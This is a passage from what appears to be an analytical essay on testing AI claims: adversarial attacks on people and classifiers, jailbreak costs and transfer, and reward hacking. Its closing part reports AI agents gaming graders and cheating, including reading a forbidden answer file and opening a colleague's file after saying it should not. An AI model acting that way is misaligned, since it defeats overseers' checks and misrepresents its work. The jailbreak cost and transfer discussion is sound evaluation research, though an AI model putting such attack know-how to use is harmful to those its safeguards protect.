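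How much one success matters also depends on whether the user can recognise it. With hate speech, the output is itself the harm. With a mathematical proof, Lean can reject thousands of bad attempts and keep the good one, so even a low success rate gives the user a valid proof. Someone trying to break into a computer can also see whether an attempt worked. But a thousand recipes for a dangerous chemical, only one of them correct, are less useful to a person who can't tell which one it is. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. A success picked out of a large search is often better evidence of what a person can do with the model.

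Testers can also count the wrong thing. In a 2023 study of automated attacks on chatbots, which Harding and Sharadin discuss, an attack succeeded if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful task. A model that gives useless instructions for building a bomb has failed to refuse, so the attack counts as a success, but the model has not shown that it can explain how to build one. An attack success rate measured this way is evidence about claims that a model will not do something, but hardly any evidence about claims that it can.

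Another reason to accept weaker evidence of a dangerous ability is that wrongly concluding that a model can't help with a weapon could be much worse than wrongly concluding that it can. This is a sound reason for caution, but it concerns the consequences of mistakes, and evaluators who rely on it should say so instead of calling one lucky success proof.

Searches for success and for failure need the same checks. A model has not shown an ability if the prompt contained the answer, or a failure if an added sentence changed the maths problem. Researchers should also report how much effort each kind of search took. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of extra training needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard it is to elicit, much as Tseng and colleagues measured robustness by the computing power needed to train an adversary.

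### Retreating to a safer claim

Under the third view, a failure counts only against claims that cover it, so a developer who keeps narrowing the claim never has to accept that a failure counts. When a search refutes "better than any person", the developer can fall back on "better than people in ordinary games", and then on "can beat professionals". Each new claim may be true, and each is harder to refute than the one before.

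A customer who reads that a model can do her accounts will probably assume that it usually gets them right. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the statement might mean only that the model gets them right with the best prompt anybody has found. They distinguish this general ability from deployment-specific ability, which evaluators test while holding fixed everything that users cannot change. An advertisement is normally about deployment-specific ability, so a failure under the customer's conditions should count against it even if a better prompt would have prevented the failure.

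The best reply to the retreat is to fix the claim and the conditions before testing. The developer would name the version of the system, the inputs, anything an attacker may do and the result that would refute the claim. A failure under those conditions would then count, and nobody could call the conditions unsuitable afterwards. Harding and Sharadin's procedure is less strict. Evaluators register in advance their test of whether the model is trying, but they may still run the model under several sets of conditions and judge it by the set in which it does best. That is reasonable for a claim that a model can do something under some conditions, but a claim about a product needs the stricter rule. Rabanser and colleagues propose a similar rule, in which a company sets minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to live use. The right levels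 depend on the job. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, they write, but unacceptable if it works without supervision.

Developers do some of this, unevenly. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) is a fairly good example. It reports the attempts of OpenAI's model at all ten research problems that outside mathematicians had set. OpenAI judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct and changed its mind about one. OpenAI did not control the set of problems, so it could not drop the failures, but the changed verdict shows that the standard for a correct proof also needs to be settled.

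In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results with a Lean proof for each. These are excellent evidence of what the model can do, but they don't give a success rate. The software developer Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. The October release did include the total number of problems tried, about 4,000. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs in that release came with the prompts that produced them, so outsiders know little about the conditions under which the model produced the others.

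Tests of agents and defences also have gaps. Rabanser and colleagues observe that current agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment, which lets a developer describe the result as reliability. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, works under written rules, so the company can't dismiss a successful attack within those rules as unfair, but it can still say that no real attacker would have found it.

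## Whether people would fail under the same search

A developer whose system fails under an automated search can also reply that people would have failed too, if anyone could search for their weaknesses as thoroughly. This reply is important when the claim compares the system with people. A finding supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. Suppose an unlimited search would find some failure in every player, human or machine. Then

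P(a failure turns up, given that the machine is worse than people) = P(a failure turns up, given that it is better) = 1,

and the finding leaves the comparison where it was. A machine's worst-case failure rate, *w*(*B*), counts against it in a comparison only if people's rate would be lower at the same budget *B*.

The reply is no defence of a claim that a system will not do Y, which makes no comparison with people.

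### Preparing for Magnus Carlsen

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one reader objected that people had only carried out a strategy against KataGo that a program had found using a great deal of computing power. The essay's author replied that anyone preparing to play the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer, and would use any refutation it found of an opening he liked. The author saw no more reason to credit the computer with the win than to credit a friend or an opening book that had supplied the same line.

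The reader then imagined a challenger who trains a program to beat a perfect simulation of Carlsen, querying the simulation millions of times. The reader thought it would be "pretty borderline" whether the challenger was the one beating Carlsen.

The author assumes that a game tests what two players know when they sit down, wherever they learned it. This answer works best if both sides can prepare. Another commenter expected Carlsen to have a reply ready for any such refutation, which he might be saving for a stronger opponent, but the copy of KataGo under attack could not prepare. The reader assumes that a win should reflect the winner's own ability, and that enough outside help makes it somebody else's win. The reader's answer also depends on the kind of access the challenger has to Carlsen's play. Published games show only what he chose to play, while a simulation of him would show how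 he responds to any move.

The author replied that nobody can memorise a whole tree of winning lines, so the computer has to supply something short enough to learn and general enough to use in new positions, which chess players would call a tactic or a strategy. The author made one exception. If the computer discovered that two silly opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, after which he played at random, using them would not count as beating him at chess. The ring attack falls between these cases, because a person can learn it from examples but still has to play Go reasonably well to set it up.

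Both sides were arguing about who deserves credit for the win, but the author made a more useful point about what the loss shows about the loser. The author expected that a search of Carlsen's play would find flaws, but that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. KataGo, by contrast, lost to an adversary that amateurs can beat. If a player that weak could exploit Carlsen, Carlsen would have to be missing something that ordinary players know. But the author's expectation is a guess, since nobody has run the search.

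### Altered pictures

Researchers have run this kind of search on human vision. They can't calculate how changing a picture would change a person's brain output, so they develop the attack on image classifiers and test whether it also works on people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested people on photographs altered to fool ten classifiers at once. Before altering the photographs, they gave each classifier an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They showed the photographs to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog or spider and snake.

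Any damage makes a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also applied the same pattern of changes upside down. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of this design. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target label more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

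The short exposure handicaps people, but it arguably makes the comparison fairer. The classifiers passed information through their layers once, in one direction, and a glimpse gives the brain little time to go back over a picture. Firestone's rules for fair comparisons include this kind of matching. With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of one photograph. For example, they might see two versions of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and say which looked more like a cat. The alterations changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. People's choices changed when they were asked about trucks instead, so they weren't simply picking the more distorted picture.

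Even changes of two steps had a small but reliable effect. In the experiment with two target labels, people made the choice the attack intended 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier not used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The attack made people lean slightly towards the wrong label, whereas classifiers typically switch to it. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that classifiers learn from still photographs and are trained only to assign labels. They cite evidence that networks trained on more data or on several tasks resist attacks better, so the gap may shrink.

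Image changes designed with a different kind of classifier affected people much more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used classifiers trained on attacked images to resist small alterations. They showed 119 people photographs of nine kinds of animal for a fifth of a second each. When the changes were designed only to hide the original animal, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched it. When they were designed to make the photograph look like a particular other animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

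The size of these changes needs some care. Each picture consists of 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, and Gaziv and colleagues measured a change by the square root of the sum of its squares. They allowed a total of 30, while two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would move each value by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. That is more than Veerabadran and colleagues allowed for any value. Still, random changes of this size do not alter what people see. People, like the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, can withstand random noise and fail when a search picks the changes.

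Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second copy of the classifier, trained from a different random start and not used to guide the search. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted this copy. People therefore had an advantage, but a far smaller one than the comparison with ordinary classifiers suggests.

It is less clear that the people were wrong. If someone alters a picture of a dog until most viewers see a frog, it may now be a picture of a frog. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label of the original photograph. Elsayed and colleagues had warned that any attempt to fool people with unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labelling. The same problem can make a classifier look worse than it is. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution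 Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows that attacks within the usual limit on changes can make a house look like a road to people as well. Standard tests would mark the classifier wrong for answering "road".

### Guessing the machine's answer

Some searches produce patterns that look like nothing in particular, but which a classifier confidently labels as objects. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out how a classifier labels such images. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, using five sets of images, including abstract shapes, coloured static, altered digits and 3D objects with misleading textures. In most of the experiments, people guessed which label a machine had given each image.

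Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data to calculate how often people agreed.

| Experiment | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract shapes, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
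| Abstract shapes, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract shapes, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| The same, but asking "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A person who guesses on all 48 images will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those with exactly one. For people who guess blindfolded, this gives

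26.4% + ½ × 37.2% ≈ 45%.

The 88% is well above that, so the agreement is real. But none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they replaced the random alternatives with labels that suited the image about equally well. For example, the classifier labelled an image containing a glowing orange curve a volcano, and people could choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. People agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The classifier had chosen from all 1,000 of its labels with more than 99% confidence.

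The choice of image mattered as much. When the researchers picked the least convincing of five images for each label, people's agreement with the classifier fell below chance, although the classifier was equally confident about all five. For static that the researchers generated themselves, agreement was at chance. They also tried images that fooled at least nine of ten classifiers, since images that fool so many classifiers might also fool people. When the alternatives were well matched, people agreed with the classifiers slightly less often than they would by chance.

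These experiments bear on whether the machine's answer was as strange as it looked. They don't show people failing, because someone who correctly guesses that a machine said "volcano" has made no mistake. As Zhou and Firestone point out, a classifier can't label a pattern as merely looking like something. That limitation reasonably explains the answers for some of the images, but Dujmović and colleagues show that it doesn't explain them for the many images in which people find no resemblance at all.

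Zhou and Firestone also suggest that people may miss some of the patterns only because their eyes are not sharp enough. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same search produced some images that people could match and others that they couldn't, and that some attacks only change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), such comparisons generally find systematic differences between people and models, with or without a time limit.

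### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closer to the attack on KataGo by training an opponent to exploit people. They trained a neural network to predict the choices of people who had played a simple game. They then froze this network, trained an adversary against it, and had the adversary play against new people.

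In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, but it tried to make people prefer one of them. The 157 players chose that square 70% of the time. The adversary typically rewarded it early and assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose it.

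A second adversary worked on a test of attention with 350 signals, in which people had to press a key for the common signal but not for the rare one. The adversary changed only the timing of the rare signals, which raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7. In the third game, a person could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to pay back. An adversary that aimed to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid at random.

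Only the attention test produced clear mistakes. A player who has seen one square pay and the other not pay has good reason to prefer the first, even though the adversary controlled that evidence. The same method has since worked on more realistic decisions. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes training a model of how people respond to an AI's advice, for example when judging whether a text is toxic, and using it to choose misleading explanations for that advice. The explanations easily shifted people's decisions, and people often noticed nothing wrong.

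### Why people are harder to search

KataGo's adversary could play a fixed copy of the program for as long as its training lasted, but nobody can copy a person, freeze them and query them indefinitely. Dezfouli and colleagues say that training their adversary directly on people was infeasible because people respond slowly and the training needs too many examples.

Each attack on people therefore came from a search against a model standing in for human vision, and an imperfect model will miss some weaknesses, so Gaziv and colleagues call their results lower bounds. People would have seemed nearly immune to changes of this size if judged only by attacks designed with ordinary classifiers. Attacks designed with a better model then changed nine answers in ten. People may have further weaknesses that no current model of human vision can reveal.

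The Go result has the same gap. Amateurs beat the adversary, but it had trained only against KataGo, so those games tested whether its attack transferred to people. The adversary also did badly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, even though they misjudge rings too. Amateurs know how to handle rings, so they don't share this weakness, but their wins don't show that an adversary trained against a particular amateur would fail to find a different one.

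People also learn during an attack. A player who has lost a ring once will watch for it in the next game, while a frozen program can lose the same way a hundred times. In Brockbank and Vul's *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, pairs of people played 300 rounds and exploited patterns they found in each other's choices. People can therefore exploit each other without a machine's help, but both sides can adapt. Learning can also be the weakness. In the game with two squares, the adversary worked entirely through what people learned from their rewards.

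This kind of learning counts when the claim compares people and programs over a long match, but not when the claim is about the quality of play in a single game.

### Conditions for a fair test

A test of whether people would fail under the same search would need several things:

- **Equal access.** The search should run against a stand-in for the person and a stand-in for the machine, and the testers should then try the results on the originals. Comparing people with the very classifier that guided the search favours people.
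- **Equal budgets.** Both searches should get the same computing power, the same number of tries and the same limit on changes to the input.
- **The same task.** People and machines should choose from the same answers, under time limits that the testers can justify.
- **An independent right answer.** Elsayed and colleagues give the example of whether a number is prime. Games and arithmetic also qualify, but many altered pictures do not.
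- **A control for ordinary damage.** The flipped patterns served this purpose for pictures.
- **Equal chances to learn.** Each person could meet the attack only once, as if frozen, or the machine's developers could retrain it between games.
- **Cases fixed in advance.** Dujmović and colleagues moved agreement from well above chance to below it just by choosing different images.

The game with two squares meets more of these conditions than the picture experiments. Dezfouli and colleagues also attacked a simple learning algorithm, using the same method and the same limit of 25 rewards per square. The algorithm chose the target square 73% of the time, close to the 70% for people. Each adversary was much less effective against the other kind of player, with rates of 55% and 58% in simulations, so testing people only with an attack built for machines would have made them look more robust than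 they are. But a basic learning algorithm is very different from a superhuman Go program, and its preference for the target square was no more clearly a mistake than people's.

In Go, testers could train a program on an amateur's games to imitate that amateur, train an adversary against the imitation, and then have the amateur play the adversary. Work on chess suggests how good the imitation might be. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the program Maia predicted people's moves correctly just over 52% of the time at best. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) found that models adjusted to one player predicted that player's moves better than general models did. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), a later version of Maia can adjust to a player from as few as 20 games, but the usual measure, the share of moves predicted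 correctly, doesn't capture how much people's decisions vary.

An adversary would make these errors matter more. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that it may push the imitation into situations its training data did not cover, where it predicts poorly. The adversary would then exploit the imitation's mistakes instead of the player's. A strategy that beat a simulated Carlsen a million times might therefore fail against Carlsen himself.

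## Who would find the failure outside the laboratory

Training an adversary against an imitation of Carlsen would require computing power, skill and a motive. Developers similarly argue that a research team with a model's weights and a large budget may find a failure that no criminal would ever reach, and that such a failure should not count against the product.

The objection is about harm, so it matters for claims that a system will not do Y when outsiders attack it, but not for claims about ability. If KataGo lacks a piece of knowledge that amateurs have, that gap exists whether or not anybody has a motive to exploit it.

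### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected the best-known evidence for the objection. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients or adversarial examples. A security company also gave them data from its working detector of phishing pages, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike its training data. The researchers examined a small set of the others by hand and found tricks that were already decades old.

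They also describe Facebook's spam filter. An attacker has to get past several layers of checks, and the first layers block anyone who sends queries in bulk. The verdict also comes with a delay, so an attacker whose search relies on quick feedback would learn little from it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about programs that watch a network for intruders, which outsiders can't freely query either.

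This evidence has gaps. The phishing data covered only pages for which the detector gave an uncertain result, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been in the sample. A successful attack that nobody noticed would not be in a public database either. The slides for the paper end by returning to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)."

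Attackers can also search for failures without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the same objection and replies that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. Criminals may therefore automate their search even if they don't compute gradients.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that when Microsoft's red team attacked products, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Hand-written jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, circulate on online forums much more widely than machine-made ones. An attack that works on the bare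 model may also fail against the finished product, which has filters and other software around it, though that software can have its own weaknesses.

These findings help developers less than they seem to. Apruzzese and colleagues reason that a real attacker takes the cheapest route to the goal. If the available routes cost *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, the attacker pays

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ).

A failure that costs $10,000 to find does not matter while attackers can use a $20 trick instead. It starts to matter once the developer has blocked that trick and every other failure that costs less than $10,000 to find. A developer who dismisses the expensive failure because attackers have easier options is therefore admitting that the product has easier failures.

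### What an attack costs

For a long time, researchers rarely measured how much money or labour an attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour. Most attack papers counted queries instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

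More recent tests measure how much time and money an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) poses as an attacker and looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, its testers had found one in every system they had examined. For two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first for biological misuse, using a jailbreak that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second with a new one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at AISI, put the time needed across providers' latest models at roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

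*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the research group that Gleave leads, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, and Grok 4.5 for only $24 in its weakest domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

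The objection about money fails at $24, which anyone curious can pay. At $14,000 it has some force for individuals, though not for an organised group. But the $14,000 figure is based only on the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and someone else may know a cheaper one.

The cost of finding an attack also differs from the cost of using it. If a search costs *F* and each use costs *c*, an attacker who uses the result *n* times pays

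*F*/*n* + *c*

per use. A $14,000 jailbreak that a group uses a thousand times costs $14 a time to find. If somebody publishes it, the next attacker pays nothing for the search, as with the jailbreak that took AISI's expert ten minutes. Developers can keep *n* small by noticing the attack and blocking it quickly, so the speed of the repair belongs in any estimate of the danger.

One jailbreak can have large consequences even if few people know how to use it. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. FAR.AI published its favourable result for the model a month later.

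AISI attributes most of the difference in how well models withstand attack to how much effort the company puts into its defences. In data from a public contest, it found that differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

### Searching in private

A company that serves a model from its own computers can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and ban the people who send them. It loses these controls when it releases the weights. An attacker with a private copy has white-box access and can search for failures undetected for as long as the hardware lasts.

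For many purposes, an attacker with an open-weight model won't need to search for a failure. AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and that users can switch off any separate monitoring program. The developer can't repair copies that other people hold. The claim that the model "will not help with Y" therefore fails almost at once if the threat model includes anyone who can download and modify it.

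Someone who can use an open model without safeguards has a reason to attack a closed one only if the closed one is better. The lead of closed models has shrunk in at least one field, hacking. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies to mean that they no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be reserved for well-meaning users.

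This weakens the objection about access, but it also makes some of the failures less serious. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from an open model, jailbreaking the closed model adds only a few months' worth of capability, although the developer's claim about its own model is still false.

### AI agents as attackers

The argument about skill has weakened more than the rest of the objection, because AI systems can now design the attacks themselves, as in *Claudini*, *AutoRISE* and OpenAI's GPT-Red. Researchers produced all three, and few criminals could afford the computing power that GPT-Red took. But an attacker with such an agent no longer needs to be an expert in machine learning.

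AI's progress in hacking, which people often cite as further evidence, concerns finding flaws in ordinary programs such as web browsers, not attacking AI models.

The evidence that AI models are getting better at attacking software is strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews what was public about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations. The review separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

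Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after some of the organisations gained access to Mythos. But Anthropic's programme to secure important software also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the rise may have come from more searching rather than a better model. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly made fewer false reports and judged better which flaws were serious.

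Early users still had to supply some of the expertise. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that people still had to direct the models and check their findings. In 2025, AISI's models could seldom get beyond the first stage of a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Kovacs' *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest range AISI had built.

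Some of this skill at hacking software should carry over to attacks on models, since both involve forming a guess, testing it and revising it. But software gives an attacker clearer feedback, because a program either crashes or doesn't, and a working exploit proves the flaw is real. When a model answers a forbidden question, somebody has to judge whether the answer is correct. Progress in hacking software is therefore a reason to expect searches for model failures to become easier, but it doesn't measure how much effort those searches take.

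### When an attack transfers

An attacker who can't search the target has to rely on transfer. For image classifiers, a little geometry explains when this should work. A small change *δ* to a picture raises the error score of model B by about

*g*_B · *δ*,

where the gradient *g*_B lists how strongly each colour value affects B's score. An attacker who has only model A will choose *δ* to follow A's gradient, *g*_A. As a share of the greatest effect that a change of this size could have on B, the effect is then

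cos *θ* = (*g*_A · *g*_B) / (|*g*_A| |*g*_B|),

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. In a picture with 150,528 colour values, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.003, so the change would do almost nothing to B. If an attack transfers well, the two models must have something in common.

An attack found on one model may work on others because they learned from similar data. Networks trained on the same photographs may all come to rely on the invisible patterns found in the experiment with relabelled dogs and ships. Language models read much of the same text, have similar designs and go through similar safety training, and some learn directly from other models' answers. An attack that works through the meaning of a sentence might also transfer more easily than a finely tuned pattern, much as Pelrine could take the plan of the ring attack on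 KataGo and carry it out by hand against Leela Zero.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, expected images that jailbroke one model to jailbreak others, but the images mostly failed to transfer. They worked with more than 40 open models that take images and text. With white-box access, they could always produce an image that jailbroke the model under attack. They then showed the image to other models. A language model scored how harmful and helpful the answers were, and the score reached about 87.5% on the attacked model.

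| Model that received the image | Result |
|---|---|
| A different model, even with the same vision or language component | little or no transfer |
| A different model, after an attack on eight models at once | no transfer |
| Same starting point, but trained in two stages instead of one | no transfer |
| Same model after three times as much training | about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
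| Same starting point, with extra training data | rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |

The attacks transferred well only when the researchers attacked eight near-copies of the target together, and even then they failed against the model with two-stage training. Few outsiders have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model. The result is less reassuring for products built on open-weight models, since an attacker may be able to download the original and several variants.

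Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim such attacks are impossible. They also contrast their result with text attacks. Text attacks that a 2023 study developed on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, though Schaeffer and colleagues point to a later paper that questions how well these attacks transfer. In September 2026, a guest on CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described jailbreaks that researchers had found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to leading systems. The account includes no success rates, so it shows only that transfer still happens.

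A low rate of transfer may be enough for a patient attacker. If each attack has a 5% chance of working on the target, independently of the others, then 60 attacks give

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

as the chance that at least one works. Independence is a generous assumption, because a defence that stops one attack will often stop its relatives. The attacker also has to send all 60 to the real system, where the developer may notice. But nobody should read a 5% transfer rate as 95% protection.

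### What the attacker gets

A successful attack may yield nothing useful, depending on what the attacker wants. Someone who tricks an assistant into sending a private file gets the same file however badly the model was reasoning. But someone who wants instructions for a difficult task needs them to be right, and an attack that disturbs a model enough to stop it refusing may also make its answers worse.

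The universal jailbreaks AISI found extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which is evidence against relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers less accurate. AISI cautions that its measure of how often models comply with harmful requests doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Red teams seldom check. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, observe that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that their reports rarely compare the result with what a determined person could do using a search engine. They propose measuring uplift directly, by the ratio

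*U* = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people with ordinary tools).

They would also test the model alone, to see whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. If the ratio *U* is 1, the model adds nothing. If people without the model always fail and some people with it succeed, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

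The ratio can hide the size of the risk. *U* is 5 whether the model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. If nobody succeeds without the model, a single lucky participant who succeeds with it could make *U* infinite. Reports need to give both rates as well as the ratio.

AISI has run one comparison of this kind. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. The group with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, *U* depends on how often the internet group succeeded. If 10% of that group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with a model, so *U* would be 3.4. If half had succeeded, the figure with a model would be 82%, and *U* only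 1.6. Writing a feasible protocol also falls short of completing the experiment. Unlike an attack success rate, though, the study measures what a model adds for a novice.

The objection that a jailbreak yields only worthless answers can be valid, but it needs its own evidence. A developer who raises it should compare those answers with the ones the model gives without safeguards and with what people can find elsewhere.

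### Training as an adversary

Every version of the objection so far assumes that an attacker has to come from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, a second model or a person. Write its score for an attempt *x* as

*r*(*x*) = *q*(*x*) + *e*(*x*),

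where *q* is the real quality of the work and *e* is the grader's error. Training raises *r*. It does so whether the increase comes from better work or from attempts that the grader overrates. When better work is hard to produce, the grader's errors may be the easier source of reward.

This is an unintended search for inputs on which the grader fails. It resembles the training of KataGo's adversary, except that the developer supplies the access and computing power, and nobody needs to be skilled or malicious. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from Gleave's group, makes this argument about "helper" systems that train or check a main system. When the helper's feedback is the reward, training optimises the main system partly to exploit the helper. The essay notes that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process", meaning the ordinary training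 algorithm.

A grader that rarely makes mistakes can still be exploited during training. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 happens to hit on a trick that earns full marks for bad work. A person who checked a few hundred attempts would probably never see it. A training run with a million attempts would encounter it about a hundred times even if the model did not change, and each time training would make the trick more common. A developer may have correctly claimed that the grader agreed with experts on nearly all ordinary answers, but the training run replaces those answers with ones selected for high scores.

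This has happened in commercial training. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a run that Anthropic rolled back after its agents learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, and to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. It also cites earlier experiments in four domains where stronger optimisation raised the measured reward while the intended performance fell.

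*CheatBench* tests how trained agents behave when they could get a good result dishonestly. In one task, an agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, and the researchers leave a file with the coordinates where the agent can find it. Noticing the file is allowed, but reading it counts as cheating. Across ten categories, nine current agents had overall cheating rates ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's work, and opened the colleague's file in its next step.

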